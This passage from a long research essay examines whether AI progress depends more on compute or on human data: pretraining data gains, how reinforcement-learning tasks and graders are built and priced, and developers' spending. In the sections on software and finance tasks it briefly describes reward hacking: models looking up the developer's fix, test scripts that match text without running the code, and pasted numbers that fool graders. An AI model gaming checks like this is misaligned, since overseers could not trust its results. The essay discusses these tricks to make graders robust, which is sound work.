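Some people who replied to Byrnes argued that he had left too much out. One listed more than a dozen techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, including a training procedure that may double efficiency by itself. The same person pointed out that Gopher, from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. This could be evidence that DeepMind, which built Gopher, had unpublished algorithms. But Byrnes noted that Gopher's training data included about 20 times as much text from books, so better data might equally explain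 the result.

### Compute at the frontier

For the best models of each period, compute has mattered more than better data or algorithms. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute, release date and developer to explain its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the top models. Over the whole period, improvements shared across the industry had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

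Mertens and colleagues also say that compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. This looks too high, because Llama 2 took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed eight times as much compute as Grok 4, the largest run on Epoch AI's list. Compute grew about 600-fold from Llama 2 to Grok 4. Even with that smaller increase, compute would have contributed about three times as much as the shared improvements, on a logarithmic scale.

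For smaller models, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on the same test fell 50-fold. Developers also differed by a factor of up to 61 in how much they got from their compute. Mertens and colleagues call this "secret sauce", but the term covers good datasets and larger models to learn from as well as clever algorithms, so the finding doesn't settle whether data or algorithms matter more.

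### What would happen if data stopped improving?

How much AI progress would slow without data improvements depends on how fast software has been improving. In Patel and Han's experiment, data accounted for about two thirds of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The table applies that share to three of the yearly rates above to show how long effective compute would take to grow a thousandfold if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year.

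| Software gain per year | Years if data keeps improving | Years if data stops improving |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han) | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1.8 | 2.9 |

At the lowest rate, progress would slow only a little, because most of it comes from growth in compute. At Epoch AI's rate, the same improvement would take over 60 percent longer. All of these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that extra compute helps as much as before even when there is no new text to use it on.

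That assumption is doubtful. Mertens and colleagues measure compute by multiplying model size by the amount of text, so part of the progress they credit to compute comes from more data. Under the equal-proportion rule, a 600-fold increase in compute means about 24 times as many parameters and 24 times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues also gave their larger models proportionally more text, so their results can't show whether the Transformer's advantage would keep growing if the model grew but the amount of text didn't.

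The Chinchilla gain depends on having much more text. Extrapolated to Grok 4's compute, Kaplan's formula gives about 0.7 trillion training tokens, while Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 41 trillion. A developer without that much text could not get the full benefit of one of the two largest gains in Gundlach and colleagues' list.

If compute stopped growing as well, gains from algorithms would slow. Using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP from 2017 to 2025, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless compute grows. Without more compute, researchers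 would also find it harder to recognise good ideas whose advantage appears only in large runs.

If past progress came mainly from better data, the short-run prospects are better. Developers can keep improving a dataset after it stops growing by filtering, mixing and rewriting the text they already have. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale do. But selecting from a fixed stock of text must have diminishing returns, and Patel and Han expect pretraining progress to stall if synthetic data can't add to the stock.

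### The work behind better data

Better data can come from different mixtures of human work and compute. For OpenWebText, Reddit users filtered pages for free by voting on links. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes the simple rules used to remove boilerplate, near-copies and non-English pages from C4, another early web dataset. Later teams trained models to judge the pages. Researchers still had to decide what counts as a good page and run experiments to check, but they didn't have to read every page themselves.

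Some of the compute used to produce better data also goes uncounted. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of the performance of the larger BERT model while using 3 percent of its training compute. That apparent gain of more than 30 times leaves out the compute used to train BERT, whose output DistilBERT learned from. Likewise, any dataset that a stronger model wrote or rewrote depends on the compute used to train that model.

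Patel and Han's 12-fold gain involved very little new writing by paid experts. It came mostly from researchers and computers making better use of pages that people had already put on the web for other reasons. This is evidence that research labour and compute can get more out of existing text. It is weak evidence about the value of data labour, because neither Patel and Han nor Gundlach and colleagues tested the expert answers and practice tasks that developers now use in post-training.

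## How much human work does reinforcement learning need?

In reinforcement learning, people do most of their work before training starts. They supply tasks and a way to mark the answers, and the model then uses compute to produce its own practice. A task taken from an existing software project can need almost no new human work, while realistic banking tasks took about 57 hours each in one well-documented project. Developers can use each task many times, which reduces the total human work. But skills learned this way often carry over poorly to other kinds of work, so developers may need separate tasks for each kind.

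### How a model learns from its own attempts

A developer puts the model in an RL environment, a simulated setting such as a copy of a website or a software project, and gives it a task. The model tries the task many times, and its attempts differ because it chooses each token partly at random. An automatic grader scores every attempt. The grader may be a program that runs tests, or another AI model that checks the work against a list of criteria called a rubric. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

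A common method, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others on the same task:

advantage = (score − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

Suppose the model makes 64 attempts, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. If 16 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.7 and each failure −0.6. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 7.9, so training strongly reinforces that rare solution. If all 64 fail or all succeed, no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing.

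Useful tasks are therefore hard but not impossible. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, but only a 15 percent chance in eight. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training environments for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested dropping a task once the rate reaches about 70 percent.

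Large collections of problems can contain few useful ones. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) combined about 78,000 public mathematics problems and found that only 12.2 percent were in the useful range for the model being trained. Training on about 862 useful problems worked better than training on a typical mixture of 7,000.

If a model attempts one task 64 times and generates 100,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 6.4 million tokens, about as much text as 70 novels, without a person writing any of it. In chess, the rules also provide the environment and the grader, but for most office work people have to build both.

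### From a bug report to a training task

Software training tasks need the least new human work when they reuse what programmers have already done. Programmers share code on GitHub, where users report bugs and developers submit fixes, often with tests to check them. In *SWE-Universe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned 807,693 of these fixes into training tasks for Alibaba's Qwen models.

One example is a login bug in a JavaScript project. The bug report provides the instructions, the code from before the fix provides the environment, and the developer's tests provide the grader. An AI agent installs the software and writes a script to run the tests. The script must fail on the broken code and pass on the repaired code. Some scripts meet this condition by searching the files for the expected lines instead of running the program, so a second AI check rejects those.

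The finished tasks still have flaws, such as vague instructions or tests that check something other than what was asked. But making them takes almost no new human work, because the original developers had already written the fixes and tests for their own reasons. As with web text, the supply of such work is finite. Chen and colleagues started with 33.3 million code changes from five years of GitHub. Only about a million passed their main filters, and they have already used most of those.

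Mechanize, a company that sells RL environments, builds harder software tasks by hand. An engineer looks for something that current models do badly, writes the instructions, and builds a grader from tests and a rubric. This takes about a week, even with AI agents writing most of the code, and most of that time goes into fixing the grader. In one failed design, the grader checked for work in a project's main copy, so the model scored zero because it had reasonably put its work in a separate copy.

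Graders also have to be hard to cheat. For instance, if a coding environment includes the project's later history, the model can look up the developer's fix. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the most important sign of quality was robustness against such tricks, which are known as reward hacking.

Reusing software could reduce the human work needed to build some tasks. Mechanize's *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* proposes asking models to copy existing programs, starting with simple command-line tools. The grader can then compare the copy with the original program.

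### From a banker's request to a training task

GitHub stores millions of requests, solutions and tests together, and finance has no public equivalent. So for *BankerToolBench*, Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026) had 172 current and former investment bankers create 100 tasks. The researchers work for Handshake AI, which sells training data. They intended the tasks for testing models but built them as an RL environment.

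In one task, the model must build a spreadsheet showing how buying the software company PagerDuty would affect Datadog's earnings per share if Datadog paid in cash, in shares, or in a mixture of both. To create a task like this, a banker writes a request based on a real past job, gathers any files it needs, and does the work to produce a reference solution. The banker then compares this solution with an AI model's attempt and writes a rubric. A second banker reviews everything, and they revise it until both are satisfied. Two more bankers must then approve it.

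The bankers worked for over 5,700 hours, or 57 hours per finished task. Doing a task took five hours on average, so about nine tenths of the labour went into designing, grading and reviewing, and into drafts the project rejected.

*FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) reports times for separate steps. Designing five tasks for one type of financial model took about 27.5 hours, or 5.5 hours each. In a sample of ten tasks, experts took an average of 18.3 hours to build the model and over 2.5 hours to grade an attempt. The table compares these times with those for the two kinds of software task.

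| Step | Bug fix from GitHub | Software task built by hand | Financial model in *FrontierFinance* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the task | No new work | Smaller part of a week | 5.5 hours |
| Solving it once | No new work | No separate step | 18.3 hours |
| Grading | No new work | Most of a week, to build the grader | 2.5 hours per attempt |
| Total | Close to zero | About 40 hours | About 26 hours, plus review |

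The 26 hours include grading only one attempt. Grading 64 attempts by hand would take 160 hours, so training needs an automatic grader. That is difficult to build for a financial model, because there are many acceptable ways to build the spreadsheet and many possible errors. In the Datadog task, one AI model calculated the results elsewhere and pasted the numbers into the spreadsheet. They looked plausible, but nothing updated when a user changed the purchase price, so the spreadsheet was useless to a banker.

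The rubrics in *BankerToolBench* have about 150 criteria each, partly because different bankers noticed different flaws in the same work. An AI grader using them agreed with bankers 88 percent of the time, about as often as bankers agreed with each other. In *FrontierFinance*, detailed rubrics raised the correlation between an AI grader's scores and experts' scores from 0.20 to 0.62. The grader still scored AI-written work too generously, so without people to check its scores, training could reward spreadsheets that only look good.

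Training on the bankers' tasks did improve models' scores. Lau and colleagues trained two small models on 80 of the tasks and tested the models on the other 20. One model's score rose from 1 to 13 percent and the other's from 3 to 12 percent. These are large relative gains from so few tasks, though both models were still far from competent.

Financial tasks may also need more human work as models improve. The tasks in *DeepFinance* (2026), a newer test, take professionals an average of 27.1 hours instead of five, and the best AI model still scores only 57.6 percent. But some financial tasks can reuse past work, much as software tasks do. *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes an automatic method that produced 196 valuation tasks from company accounts. It grades each model's work against forecasts that professional analysts had already made, so no one had to write a new rubric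 for each company.

### What tasks and environments cost

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. A few especially complex software tasks cost $20,000. A task that only one developer may use costs four or five times as much as one the seller can offer to several.

An environment can cost more, but many tasks can share it. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. If a replica supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each. Barber and Denain heard of prices around $300,000 for a good replica of a complicated product such as Slack, which would add $1,500 per task if it also supported 200.

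A hand-built task can cost more to make than it usually sells for. Mechanize's job advertisement *AI Trainer / RL Task Designer* offers $300,000 a year for an entry-level post, or about $5,800 for the week that a task takes. At an illustrative $100 an hour, the bankers' 57 hours would cost $5,700. Sellers can recover such costs by selling a task to several developers or by charging far more than usual.

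In producing more tasks, Barber and Denain's interviewees had more trouble managing experts and checking their work than finding them. The checks included making sure that contractors weren't secretly using AI to do the work. Adding people therefore doesn't increase the supply of good tasks proportionally.

### When more tasks are worth buying

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. They are Mechanize's founders, so they would benefit if developers believed them. But their argument rests on arithmetic that anyone can check. They expected an attempt to grow to 500,000 tokens within a year, at $15 per million tokens. With 64 attempts in each of five training runs, the compute for one task would cost

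500,000 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 × 64 × 5 = $2,400

They argued that it would make little sense to use $2,400 of compute on a bad $100 task. The $15 price is what customers paid to use Grok 4, and a developer's costs may well be lower. At 100,000 tokens per attempt, which they gave as typical in 2025, the compute cost falls to $480.

A developer can use a simple rule to choose between more tasks and more attempts. Let p be the price of a task, a the cost of an attempt, and n the number of attempts at each task over its lifetime. With T tasks, the total cost is T × (p + na). Buying 1 percent more tasks raises the whole cost by 1 percent, because the new tasks need attempts too. Making 1 percent more attempts at each existing task raises only the compute part. More tasks are the better buy if they improve the model by more than

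1 + p/(na)

times as much as the same percentage increase in attempts. The table gives this threshold for 320 attempts per task.

| Price of task | Threshold at $1.50 per attempt | Threshold at $7.50 per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| $2,000 | 5.2 | 1.8 |
| $5,700 (57 hours at $100) | 12.9 | 3.4 |
| $20,000 | 42.7 | 9.3 |

When attempts are expensive, a new task can be worth $2,000 even if it is less than twice as useful as the equivalent increase in attempts at existing tasks. Cheaper attempts favour reusing existing tasks. Epoch AI thinks that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, which would also favour reuse.

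How much a new task helps depends on how often the model has already practised on the old ones. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems, keeping the total amount of practice fixed but varying the number of different problems. Using each problem up to 25 times did almost no harm, but using it 100 times led to overfitting. Up to about 25 passes, then, repeating an old problem helped about as much as buying a new one.

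If this also held for tasks costing $1,000, a developer could replace 50,000 tasks used once with 2,000 tasks used 25 times, cutting the bill from $50 million to $2 million. Reuse would also make each task worth more. Erdil and colleagues assume one pass per training run, but with 25 passes in each of five runs, the compute for one task would cost $60,000, and $20,000 for the task itself would look fairly cheap. Developers who reuse tasks therefore have reason to buy fewer of them and put more human work into each.

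Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, found a similar limit when they varied the number of attempts a model makes at each problem before it updates its parameters. With 6,000 mathematics problems, performance kept improving up to 512 attempts. With 500 problems, it stopped improving at 256, and 512 attempts caused overfitting. They also found that very large numbers of attempts help less on hard problems, because much of the compute goes to problems the model never solves.

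Choosing suitable tasks can matter more than either number. Suppose a developer makes 16 attempts at each free problem to gauge its difficulty, and 12.2 percent of the problems prove useful, as in *MagicBeanStalk*. At $7.50 per attempt, finding one useful problem costs about $980 in compute, so a carefully designed task at that price could be equally good value. Variety also helps. In *Learning from Less* (2026), training on a mixture of easy and hard counting problems was up to five times as sample-efficient as training on easy ones alone.

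These experiments used mathematics problems or simple puzzles, which are much shorter than a day of office work. On a longer task, a model might memorise the answer after fewer passes, or it might keep finding new ways to do the task. Still, the results suggest that developers can increase compute for a while before they need to buy new tasks.

### Do the skills carry over?

If practice in one kind of work also improved a model at others, developers would need tasks for only a few jobs. The evidence so far is mixed, and transfer between distant subjects looks weak. Tan and colleagues trained models on mathematics, which improved their scores on mathematics tests from school to competition level. The training barely helped with coding or science, and larger models became worse at logic puzzles.

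*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) reports the same pattern for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. Training in one setting, such as an online shop or a box-pushing puzzle, greatly improved performance there but often lowered it elsewhere.

The best results come from more realistic tasks. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) trained a model in a simulated customer-support department. The model's success rate rose by 11.4 percentage points on new tasks in the same department, and by 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests. This is encouraging, but the outside tests partly resemble the training, since all three involve using software tools and one covers retail customer service. The environment was also built by Surge, a company that sells training environments.

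All these experiments trained models in one area at a time. Large developers train on many areas together, which may work better. Even so, Forethought described transfer from reinforcement learning as "fairly limited" in September 2026. If that continues, Forethought expects that automating AI research could require separate data for most parts of a researcher's job.

If skills learned on one task transfer poorly to others, reinforcement learning could need far more human work. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI tests with a government list of 18,797 tasks that American workers do. It counts only 924 as covered, and estimates that 90 percent of working hours go to tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor sells expert-made data, so it has an interest in finding gaps. The study covers tests rather than training data, and developers' private training sets may cover much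 more. Many of the uncovered tasks are physical.

As a rough illustration, suppose each of the other 17,873 job tasks needed 100 training tasks, and each training task took 57 hours to create. That would take about 100 million hours, or a year of full-time work for 51,000 people. If each set of training tasks also taught nine related job tasks, 5,100 people would be enough. But 100 training tasks could easily be ten times too few, since small models were still far from competent after training on 80 banking tasks. Creating ten times as many would take about half a million people if each set taught only one job task, which is still fewer than the two million typists needed to retype a ten-trillion-token training set.

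### Demonstrations and workplace recordings

People can also teach a model by doing a task while software records each step. The model then learns to imitate the recording, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. OpenAI's Project Mercury reportedly collected such demonstrations from former investment bankers. The recordings can show what a finished spreadsheet doesn't, such as which figures the banker checked.

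A demonstration needs no grader, so it suits work that experts can do easily but a program can't mark. Recording one for a task in *FrontierFinance* would take an expert about 18 hours. Each demonstration gives the model only one example, whereas the model can learn from hundreds of attempts at a task with a good grader. The two methods work well together because demonstrations can teach a model enough to succeed occasionally, and reinforcement learning can then continue the training.

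Models trained by imitation can also perform poorly on unfamiliar tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tested three models in unfamiliar versions of a simulated household. Training on demonstrations raised their success rates from 5–19 percent to 63–74 percent. But on unfamiliar tasks that involved calling software functions, all three stayed below 8 percent. Letting the models also learn from the results of their own actions improved performance further.

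Recordings of ordinary work are cheaper than demonstrations made for training, because people would have done the work anyway. *TerminalWorld* (2026) created 1,530 tasks from recordings that programmers had voluntarily uploaded. The tasks include common jobs, such as managing cloud servers, that an expert-written test with 241 tasks mostly leaves out. A programmer's typed commands are easy to record and share, but recording an office worker's screen would also capture emails, customers' details and private conversations.

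### Why companies keep their data

Companies hold a lot of the material that developers lack, including past requests, drafts, corrections and finished work. A bank's files on a merger could supply a realistic task and a reference solution, and senior bankers' comments could help with the rubric. But the files also contain clients' secrets. The bankers who worked on *BankerToolBench* had to recreate their past jobs with public data, so some of their 57 hours per task went into replacing information that banks already had.

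Developers can also invent the missing files. A guest on Sequoia Capital's podcast *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* describes a legal task about an oil-tanker company's liability. Its creators used AI to help write fictional documents, then put them into copies of Google's office software. This avoids the confidentiality problem, but invented files may lack the mistakes and odd exceptions that make real work difficult.

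Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold data. If a law firm sold records of how its best lawyers work, its competitors could soon use a model trained on those records. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments* encourages companies to train models on their own expertise instead, so that they keep the knowledge. Sequoia has an interest in this advice because it invests in AI companies, but the incentive to withhold data exists regardless.

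Some companies cooperate when they expect to benefit. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and to OpenAI's shopping partnerships with Shopify, which runs online stores for merchants, and the payments company Stripe. They think these partners probably help create environments or tasks. Amazon, by contrast, has sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping agent and blocked most AI agents from its site. Where companies refuse access, developers have to pay people to rebuild the software and recreate the work.

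## What do AI companies spend on human data compared with compute?

AI companies spend far more on compute than on human data. OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to spend about a twentieth as much on data as on compute. Most compute goes to things other than final training runs, so human data can look expensive when compared with a single model's final run. Data could still limit progress if developers can't get more of it, even though it is a small share of their spending.

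### What the suppliers earn

Developers rarely publish what they pay for human data, so the clearest figures come from the companies that sell it. Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, programmers and other experts to write tasks and judge models' answers. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts Mercor's gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent of that, or $559 million, came from companies that build AI models. Mercor's top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

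Gross revenue is everything customers pay, before Mercor pays its experts. About two thirds goes to the experts, who work as contractors, according to a Chinese summary of the same report by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. That would be about $410 million for the half-year, enough at an illustrative $100 an hour for 4.1 million hours of work, or about 4,000 people working full time for six months. Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that the company's network has more than five million experts. If so, the average member earned about $80 in six months, so most probably did little or no work.

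Mercor was very small in 2024, when older suppliers had most of the market. Scale AI's revenue that year was about $870 million, and Surge AI's was reportedly over $1 billion. Scale AI expected to reach $2 billion in 2025, but Meta bought nearly half of the company that June, and Meta's rivals moved work to other suppliers. Some of Mercor's growth may therefore have come from business that Scale AI lost.

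Suppliers' revenue is an imperfect measure of what developers spend on human data, because it includes sales to other kinds of customer and leaves out developers' spending on their own data teams, text licences and legal settlements. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, for example, was about four times Mercor's 2025 revenue.

### What the developers spend

In October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for selling shares to the public. The compute figure below comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the staff figure comes from its *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026).

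| Spending in the first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion |
| Anthropic's staff | $3.15 billion |
| All model developers' payments to Mercor | $0.56 billion |

Anthropic spent 16 times as much on compute as all model developers together paid Mercor. Mercor has competitors, but even if it received only a tenth of all spending on human data, the total would be $5.6 billion, less than two thirds of what Anthropic spent on compute.

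The compute figure includes running Claude for customers as well as research and training, so it overstates what Anthropic spent on making better models. The staff figure covers the whole company, including sales and legal staff. It comes to about $1.2 million a year per employee, even using the end-of-September headcount of 5,300, so it probably includes a lot of pay in shares. Anthropic spent five to six times as much on its own employees as all developers paid Mercor.

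Reported spending plans also suggest that developers spend much less on data than on compute. By September 2025, Anthropic's leaders had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments during the following year. According to *Anthropic*, a profile by the technology research firm Sacra, the company spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic carried out this plan, environments cost about 5 percent as much as compute.

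OpenAI reportedly expected to spend about $1 billion on data in 2025, including payments to experts and for RL environments, and $8 billion in 2030. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the main figures from OpenAI's audited 2025 accounts, which a journalist made public. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, and close to half went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. If data cost $1 billion, that was 3 percent of all costs and about 6 percent of the payments to Microsoft. Some of those payments were probably Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so the comparison with compute is rough.

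Even the companies that sell human data now buy a lot of compute. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on inference (running AI models) as on employees' salaries, which don't include payments to contractors. If contractors receive two thirds of revenue and Mercor isn't losing money, inference and salaries together take at most a third of revenue, so inference takes at most a quarter. Mercor would then spend at least about 2.7 times as much on contractors as on inference. It seems to be using AI to help a fairly small staff manage a large amount of human work.

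### Which is growing faster?

Spending on both has grown fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the growth in OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year and Anthropic's quarterly compute bill at nearly $10 billion, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Sacra estimates Mercor's annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12.

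| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor's annualised revenue | $34.6 million, end of 2024 | $760 million, end of 2025 | 22 times |
| Mercor's annualised revenue | $760 million, end of 2025 | $3 billion, October 2026 | 5.2 times |
| Anthropic's quarterly compute spending | $2.0 billion, third quarter of 2025 | $9.9 billion, third quarter of 2026 | 4.8 times |

Mercor's growth doesn't show that AI developers are shifting their budgets from compute to people. The company grew 22-fold in 2025, but from almost nothing, and in 2026 its revenue grew only slightly faster than Anthropic's compute spending. The market for human data as a whole may have grown more slowly than Mercor's revenue, since Mercor has probably been taking business from competitors.

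Anthropic's spending on compute has fallen relative to its revenue, though. Using figures from the prospectus, Parekh (2026) calculates in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”* that the company spent $2.51 on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. That leaves more money for data if Anthropic wants to spend it that way. So far, most of the commitments it has disclosed are for compute. According to Sacra, Anthropic has signed purchase and lease contracts worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls due within a year.

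### Does human data cost more than training?

In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang reached nearly the opposite conclusion about 2024, estimating that human data cost about 3.1 times as much as compute. They compared the combined estimated revenues of large data suppliers, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the cost of training six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3. They concluded that human data would become the bottleneck for AI progress if the trend continued.

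The compute figure covers only the final training run of each model. It leaves out the cost of building data centres and all earlier research, including failed runs and small experiments. The data figure, by contrast, includes everything the suppliers sold that year to any developer, whether or not the data was used for a released model.

Compute costs more than human data if the comparison includes more than the final training runs. Scale AI and Surge AI together earned about $1.9 billion in 2024, so a ratio of 3.1 between data costs and final-run costs implies that the final runs cost about $0.6 billion. Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including $5 billion on research and training, and that only a minority of this went to final runs of released models.

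| Compute counted for 2024 | Cost | Suppliers' revenue divided by compute |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of six models | $0.6 billion | 3.1 |
| OpenAI's research and training | $5 billion | 0.4 |
| All of OpenAI's compute | $7 billion | 0.3 |

The bottom two rows compare the suppliers' sales to all their customers with one developer's compute spending. Including compute spending by Google, Meta, Anthropic and other developers would lower the ratios much further.

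Zhu and Kang also estimate that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while compute costs grew 1.3-fold. They say Mercor drove most of the growth in data costs, which they don't expect to last. But Mercor was too small to raise a market total that much. Even at the $100 million a year it reached in 2025, it would have been about a ninth the size of Scale AI. The 88-fold figure makes more sense as an average of the companies' separate growth rates, which would give a tiny company's growth as much weight as a large one's. It is a poor guide to how fast total spending on human data grew.

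Zhu and Kang's two case studies are more convincing, though they have limits. The Chinese company MiniMax used about $500,000 of compute and about 140,000 training samples for the reinforcement learning that produced its M1 model. At $100 each, the samples would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. A smaller project, SkyRL-SQL, taught a model to write database queries with $360 of compute and 600 examples, which Zhu and Kang value at $60,000.

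The $100 price is an assumption about what people would charge to make the samples by hand, and developers can get many samples for less from existing software projects or other models. But human data costs more than this compute at any price above $3.57 per sample in MiniMax's case, or 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, and few experts could write and check a useful task for so little.

However, both projects started with a pretrained model, and the compute figures leave out that pretraining. Zhu and Kang's argument therefore applies best to a company that adapts a free model to its own work. Mercor is now seeking such customers, and expects AI startups and large companies outside the AI industry to bring in more revenue than model developers by 2028. Paying experts could easily be the largest part of these customers' bill. It is a much smaller share of spending at OpenAI or Anthropic, which also pay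 for pretraining and failed experiments.

### The price of a human-written web

Kandpal and Raffel estimate that if the web didn't exist, paying people to write a training set would cost developers 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model. Their training costs include electricity and chips, adjusted for depreciation. For a few models, they also include engineers' pay.

The ratio varies a lot between models. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that GPT-4's training text would have cost 300 times as much as its training run, and that DeepSeek-V3's would have cost 6,000 times as much, which is well above the range in their summary. DeepSeek's ratio is so high because the company trained its model very cheaply on a large amount of text. They also compared the estimated cost of the text with the annual revenue of ten developers, and found that it was more than a tenth of revenue for eight of them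 and exceeded total revenue for three.

The largest disclosed training set has 48 trillion tokens, and training sets have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year. Matching that growth for another year would take 67 trillion new tokens. Paying people to write them would cost about $115 billion at Kandpal and Raffel's rate of about $17 billion for ten trillion, more than Anthropic's contracts require it to pay over the next year. The work would take about 15 million people typing full time, and would cost about $3 trillion if they were experts paid $100 an hour. If all of Mercor's contractors had spent the first half of 2026 typing at 30 words a minute, they would have produced about nine billion tokens, or a five-thousandth of the largest disclosed training set.

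Experts can produce far more training material by building tasks than by writing text. In the 57 hours needed to build one of the banking tasks described earlier, an expert could type about 130,000 tokens. If a model attempts the finished task 320 times and writes 100,000 tokens in each attempt, it produces 32 million tokens, or about 250 times as much. These tokens can teach a skill, and the human work behind them is affordable, but they can't replace text from the web because they come from the model and contain few new facts about the world.

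### How a small expense can hold up progress

Web text also shows why spending is a poor guide to importance. Developers got nearly all of it for free, yet they couldn't have trained their models without it.

The same can happen with an input that developers pay for. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 tasks for $2,000 each and can usefully spend up to $38,000 of compute training a model on each one. Beyond that, the model only memorises the answers. Suppose also that suppliers can't produce more good tasks this year.

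| Situation | Cost of tasks | Cost of compute | Compute that helps | Tasks' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $2 million | $38 million | $38 million | 5% |
| Twice the compute | $2 million | $76 million | $38 million | 2.6% |
| Twice the compute, and tasks cost ten times more | $20 million | $76 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Twice the compute and twice the tasks | $4 million | $76 million | $76 million | 5% |

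If the developer doubles its compute without getting more tasks, half of the compute is wasted. Only more tasks would now improve the model, but tasks have fallen to 2.6 percent of spending. If suppliers notice the shortage and charge ten times as much, that share rises to 21 percent, although the shortage is no worse. Tasks can therefore be a small share of spending even when the shortage is serious, and a larger share may only reflect higher prices.

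A small share of spending on tasks is much stronger evidence against a shortage if the developer can buy as many tasks as it likes at the current price. It would then shift money between tasks and compute until an extra dollar spent on either brought the same improvement. If tasks made up 5 percent of combined spending, adding 1 percent more tasks would cost a nineteenth as much as adding 1 percent more compute, so it would bring roughly a nineteenth of the improvement. This reasoning also requires that tasks and compute can replace each other to some extent. Economists measure how easily they can do so with the elasticity of substitution.

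Whether data is holding developers back thus depends on how easily they can get more of it. An expensive input isn't a bottleneck if suppliers can quickly produce more at the same price. Zhu and Kang's argument that high costs point to a coming bottleneck therefore has the same weakness as the argument that low costs rule one out.

Mercor's accounts offer a little evidence that experts aren't becoming very scarce. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27 percent in 2025 to 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor told investors that it expects 46 percent in 2027 and 56 percent in 2030. If experts were becoming very scarce, they could demand a larger share of what customers pay, and Mercor's margin would probably fall. The company's revenue also more than doubled in six months, so it could evidently find people to do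 the work. But margins can rise for other reasons, such as selling more software, and revenue doesn't measure how many of the tasks were good. The developers and suppliers who spoke to Barber and Denain had more trouble checking experts' work than finding experts. A shortage of reliable checking could slow developers down without making data a large part of their budgets.

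## What happened in fields that never had enough data?

In board games, compute replaced human data entirely. Programs that predict protein shapes were trained on the results of decades of earlier laboratory work. In robotics, companies still pay people to produce new data, although they now get more from each hour. Compute achieved the most where a computer could both generate attempts and score them accurately. That is largely possible in mathematics and programming, but much less so in most other work that developers want language models to do.

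### Board games

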